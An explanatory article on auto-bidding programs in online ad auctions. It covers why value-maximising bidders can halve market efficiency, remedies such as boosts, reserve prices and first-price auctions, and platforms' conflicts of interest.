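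## Automated bidding in advertising auctions

Programs on stock exchanges mostly trade for profit, as economic theory assumes. Advertisers instead tell many of the programs that buy online advertising to win as many sales as possible within a spending limit, so the usual argument for second-price auctions doesn't apply.

The market had revenues of about $260 billion in 2024. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) describes how an exchange sells a single ad. When someone opens a web page, the browser requests an ad from the exchange, the exchange collects bids from firms that represent advertisers, and the winner's ad appears milliseconds later. A major exchange runs hundreds of billions of these auctions a day. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022)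 cites a 2020 estimate that auto-bidders accounted for more than 80% of online advertising traffic.

### What an auto-bidder maximises

An advertiser doesn't choose a bid for each ad. It sets a goal, such as as many sales as possible at an average advertising cost of $20 or less, often with a daily budget. The auto-bidder then predicts how likely each viewer is to buy and turns the prediction into a bid. At a target of $20 per sale, an ad with a 5% chance of producing a sale has a value of $1. The program's task is to

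maximise the total value of the ads it wins,

subject to total payments ≤ total value, and total payments ≤ budget.

An ordinary bidder maximises value minus payment, while an auto-bidder maximises value and takes payments into account only when they reach a limit. Google researchers Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, that this goal suits advertisers who care mainly about clicks or sales and find it hard to put a money value on each one.

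Suppose one ad is worth $10 and costs $2, and another is worth $5 and costs $8. An ordinary bidder buys only the first and comes out $8 ahead. An auto-bidder buys both, because it gets $15 of value for $10. It loses $3 on the second ad and covers the loss with its savings on the first. A target for the average cost can therefore hide very expensive purchases. For example, nine sales at $15 each and a tenth at $65 average $20.

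*Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) showed that the best way to pursue this goal in second-price auctions is to multiply every value by the same number. In the example, any multiplier above 1.6 wins both ads. The program can't know future prices, so it has to find the multiplier by trial and error, raising it when spending is below the limit and lowering it when spending is above.

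### How scaled-up bids waste surplus

The standard example has two bidders and two ad slots, each sold in a separate second-price auction. The numbers here come from a construction by Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021) in *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World*.

| | Value of slot A | Value of slot B |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 10 |

If bidder 1 multiplies its values by 11, it bids 110 for A and 11 for B. It wins A for nothing, because nobody else wants it, and wins B for bidder 2's bid of 10. Bidder 1 has paid 10 for items worth 11 to it, so it is within its limit. Bidder 2 could win B only by paying 11 for something worth 10 to it. Neither can do better by changing its bids, and the total value is 11 out of a possible 20.

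The next table compares this with honest bidding by ordinary bidders.

| | Bidder 1's gain | Bidder 2's gain | Seller's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid their values | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Bidder 1 multiplies by 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

The two bidders lose 18 between them, of which the seller gains 9 and the other 9 is lost entirely. Bidder 1's program works well for an advertiser that wants sales at any price within the limit, but it loses 9 of the 10 in profit for one that wants profit.

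The same market also has an efficient equilibrium, in which bidder 2 multiplies its value by 1.2 and bids 12 for B. Bidder 1 can't afford to pay 12, because everything it could win is worth only 11. But a program that raises its bids whenever it has money to spare would probably disrupt this equilibrium. Bidder 1 gets A for free, so it always has room to bid more, and once its bid for B passes 10, bidder 2 can keep B only by paying more than B is worth to it.

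### The factor of two

As bidder 1's value for B shrinks towards zero, the market's total value falls towards half of the maximum possible. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that it never falls below half in equilibrium, however many bidders and auctions there are.

When advertisers have only a target, the best possible total value is at most twice the value the market realises. If the bidder who values an ad most wins it, the market realises the ad's full value. If someone else wins, the winner pays at least the top-value bidder's bid, which is at least the ad's value to the top-value bidder. Across all auctions, the best possible total is therefore at most the value realised plus the money spent. Nobody spends more than the value they receive, so the money spent is at most the value realised.

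The result assumes that every auto-bidder pursues its goal optimally and that the predicted values are correct. It also rules out pointless strategies, such as bidding below value with money to spare. Without that condition, Deng and colleagues note, a second-price auction could lose everything. They also compared the lowest possible efficiency under different auctions and mixtures of bidders:

| Bidders | Second-price | First-price |
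|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bidders only | 100% | 86.5% |
| Both kinds | 50% | 45.7% |
| Auto-bidders only | 50% | 50% |

These studies measure efficiency by "liquid welfare", which counts an advertiser's gains only up to what its budget and target allow it to pay. An advertiser with a budget of $100 that wins ads worth $1,000 adds only $100 to the total.

A market can do much better than these minimums. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) makes this point about first-price auctions, where the minimum is the lowest result over every possible pattern of values. The example above relies on a very unusual pattern, in which bidder 1 has no competition for A. If a third bidder valued A at 9, bidder 1 would have to pay 9 for it. Winning B as well would bring its spending to 19 for a value of 11, so B would go to bidder 2 and no value would be lost.

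The programs may also never settle. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues describes simple markets in which two bidders can end up in either of two stable states, depending on where they start, and three bidders can cycle forever. But the guarantee of half the optimum doesn't always need an equilibrium. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) proves it for a particular learning algorithm whether or not the bids converge. Steering the programs towards a good equilibrium is harder because even finding one can be computationally infeasible, a problem studied in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026).

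### Remedies and their guarantees

One remedy is to give each bidder a boost, a bonus that counts towards winning and comes off the price. Suppose the boost equals the bidder's estimated value. Bidder 2's bid of 10 for B becomes a score of 20, while bidder 1's bid of 11 becomes 12. Bidder 2 wins and pays 2, which is bidder 1's score of 12 minus bidder 2's boost of 10. Bidder 1 would have to pay 19 to take B, which it can't afford. Deng and colleagues (2021) proved that boosts of c times each bidder's value guarantee (c + 1)/(c + 2) of the optimum when advertisers have no budget limits.

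A simulation of auto-bidders used data from a major search engine, with artificial budgets and targets. The best boosts raised total value by 8.2% and revenue by about 7%. The gains in value levelled off as the boosts grew, and in theory very large boosts of this kind reach the optimum, so these auctions were probably about 92% efficient without them. The loss of about 8% is much smaller than the worst case, but this result depends on the artificial budgets and targets.

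Boosts can cost the seller a lot of revenue because they are deducted from the price. *Certified Boost Design for Quality-Aware Auto-Bidding* (2025) reports simulations in which average revenue per episode was 394.6 yuan without boosts, 375.6 with one boost design and 132.8 with another.

A platform can also set a reserve price for each bidder, which is the minimum that bidder must pay to win. This usually doesn't make an auction more efficient with ordinary bidders, but it can with auto-bidders, because it reduces what they save on cheap slots and can spend on overpaying for others. If reserves are 80% of value, bidder 1 pays 8 for A and can no longer afford 10 for B. Each slot then goes to the bidder who values it most, and the seller earns at least 16.

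Balseiro, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World*, proved that reserve prices between a fraction γ of value and the full value guarantee at least 1/(2 − γ) of the optimum, or (1 + γ)/2 if the platform adds boosts. The results also hold when ordinary bidders and auto-bidders compete together. But better estimates of value leave advertisers with less, because the same reserves guarantee the seller at least a fraction γ of the total value. Overestimates are worse because they can prevent a sale. With a reserve of 12 on A, bidder 1 couldn't buy it and the market would lose 10.

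Randomised rules need no estimates of value. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (Mehta, 2022) designs an auction for two bidders in which the higher bidder is certain to win only if its bid is at least 1.7 times the other. Otherwise it wins 60% of the time. A certain win therefore costs more than the rival's bid. Bidder 1 would have to pay about 11.16 to be sure of getting B, just over the 11 it can afford. The improvement in the guarantee is small, and both Mehta (2022) and *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding* (Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth, 2022) found that it disappears as the number of bidders grows.

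First-price auctions have the best guarantee, but only if each bidder has to use one multiplier for all its bids. If bidder 1 multiplied its values by 11, it would have to pay 110 for A. No bidder can afford a multiplier above 1, so everyone bids exactly their value and each item goes to the bidder who values it most. If bidder 1 can choose its bids separately, it can bid almost nothing for A and just over 10 for B, and the total value falls back to 11 out of a possible 20. Liaw and colleagues proved that the worst case is again exactly half of the best possible total value when bidders can do this.

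| Auction | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Second-price | 50% |
| Second-price, boosts equal to value | 67% |
| Second-price, reserves at 80% of value or more | 83% |
| Second-price, 80% reserves and boosts | 90% |
| Mehta's randomised auction, two bidders | 53% |
| Randomised first-price, two bidders | 56% |
| First-price, bids chosen freely | 50% |
| First-price, one multiplier per bidder | 100% |

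The last guarantee fails when advertisers have budgets, a problem that *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) analyses. A single multiplier can force a bidder to choose between winning nothing and overspending. With n bidders, efficiency can then be as low as 1/n. A platform also can't easily impose one multiplier on programs that other companies run.

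Several of these remedies depend on good predictions of value, but better predictions don't always help. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) studies this problem. In the two-slot example, suppose the model wrongly predicted that B was worth nothing to bidder 1. Bidder 1 would bid zero for B, and the market would realise the full value of 20. Correcting the prediction to 1 could reduce the total to 11.

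Advertisers may also gain by misstating their goals. Bidder 2 could set a looser target, so that its program bids 12 for B and wins. If bidder 1's program then drops back to a bid of 1, bidder 2 gets B very cheaply, but if it stays at 11, bidder 2 pays 11 for something worth 10. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) identifies this kind of uncertainty about how other programs will respond as a major obstacle to deciding whether an auction rewards honest goals.

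### The move to first-price auctions

Most exchanges for display ads used second-price auctions until the late 2010s. Publishers often saw a large gap between the highest bid and the second-highest, sometimes as much as 70%, and exchanges introduced adjustable price floors to capture some of it. Advertisers suspected that exchanges were setting the floors after seeing the bids. A first-price auction removes that suspicion, because the winner pays what it bid. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* estimates that Google's switch to first-price auctions in 2019 affected about half of the global market.

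Goke and colleagues studied four such switches between 2017 and 2020 on the exchange Xandr, comparing publishers that switched with others that hadn't. Prices rose by 25% to 70%. After the three later switches, the increase tended to fade within 30 to 60 days, though an alternative method showed no clear jump after the last one. This is probably because bidders kept bidding close to full value, as they should in a second-price auction, and learned only gradually to bid less. Alcobendas and Zeithammer, cited by Goke and colleagues, found that bids for about half the ads they analysed were still too high three months after a switch.

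The simulated Q-learning bidders settled on very low bids. But the field evidence on revenue is mixed, since some exchanges reported significant losses after switching.

Some surplus was probably lost as well as transferred, because bidders adjusted at different speeds. In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers using Xandr's own bidding program than for other advertisers, which suggests that Xandr's program lowered its bids more. An advertiser with a slow program could then outbid one that valued the ad more. The data can't show how often this happened, because they contain only daily totals and no losing bids.

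*Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) comes closer to measuring efficiency. It estimates what advertisers were willing to pay per sale, then varies the platform's initial assumption about how well ads will perform. Total value was about 6% higher under the best assumption than under the worst (3.8 million versus 3.6 million), while revenue varied more, from 0.8 to 1.2 million. Beyond a certain point, more optimistic assumptions raised revenue but reduced total value. A platform that chose this setting to maximize revenue would therefore lose little total value but could take much more of it from advertisers.

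### When the platform also runs the bidder

An auto-bidder may belong to an independent company or to the platform that runs the auction. If it belongs to the platform, the advertiser gives up most of its control. Deng, Golrezaei and colleagues point out in *Multi-channel Autobidding with Budget and ROI Constraints* that advertisers can't choose which individual auctions to enter on a platform, and instead authorise the platform to buy on their behalf.

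A platform that runs both the auction and the bidding tools can use boosts and reserves more easily, because it already has the value estimates they require. But it also has a conflict of interest. In the two-slot example, the seller earns 1 when both bidders bid their values and 10 when bidder 1 scales up its bids. It would earn 20 from first-price auctions with a single multiplier, which are fully efficient. The platform's interests therefore conflict more consistently with its advertisers' interests than with efficiency.

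Some evidence suggests that platforms benefit from this position. *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets* (Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues, 2025) combined experimental evidence with simulations of search auctions and found that platforms can use their superior information to raise revenue significantly, at the expense of independent advertisers. In related simulations, *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues) found that auctioneers earned substantially more when bidding programs had less detailed data on rival bids, which gives platforms a reason to withhold it. The Xandr results show, however, that a platform's own bidder can still serve advertisers better than the alternatives.

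Outsiders can't measure the efficiency of these markets directly. They would need the losing bids, the predicted values and each advertiser's goal, and platforms keep most of this private. Much of the theory comes from Google researchers. The published results of the search-engine simulations give only percentage changes.

Even the platform may not know whether an advertiser's target reflects what the advertiser wants. A shop that earns $15 per sale before advertising costs but sets a target of $20 in advertising per sale can lose $5 on each one while its auto-bidder meets the target exactly. The platform would still count each sale as $20 of value.
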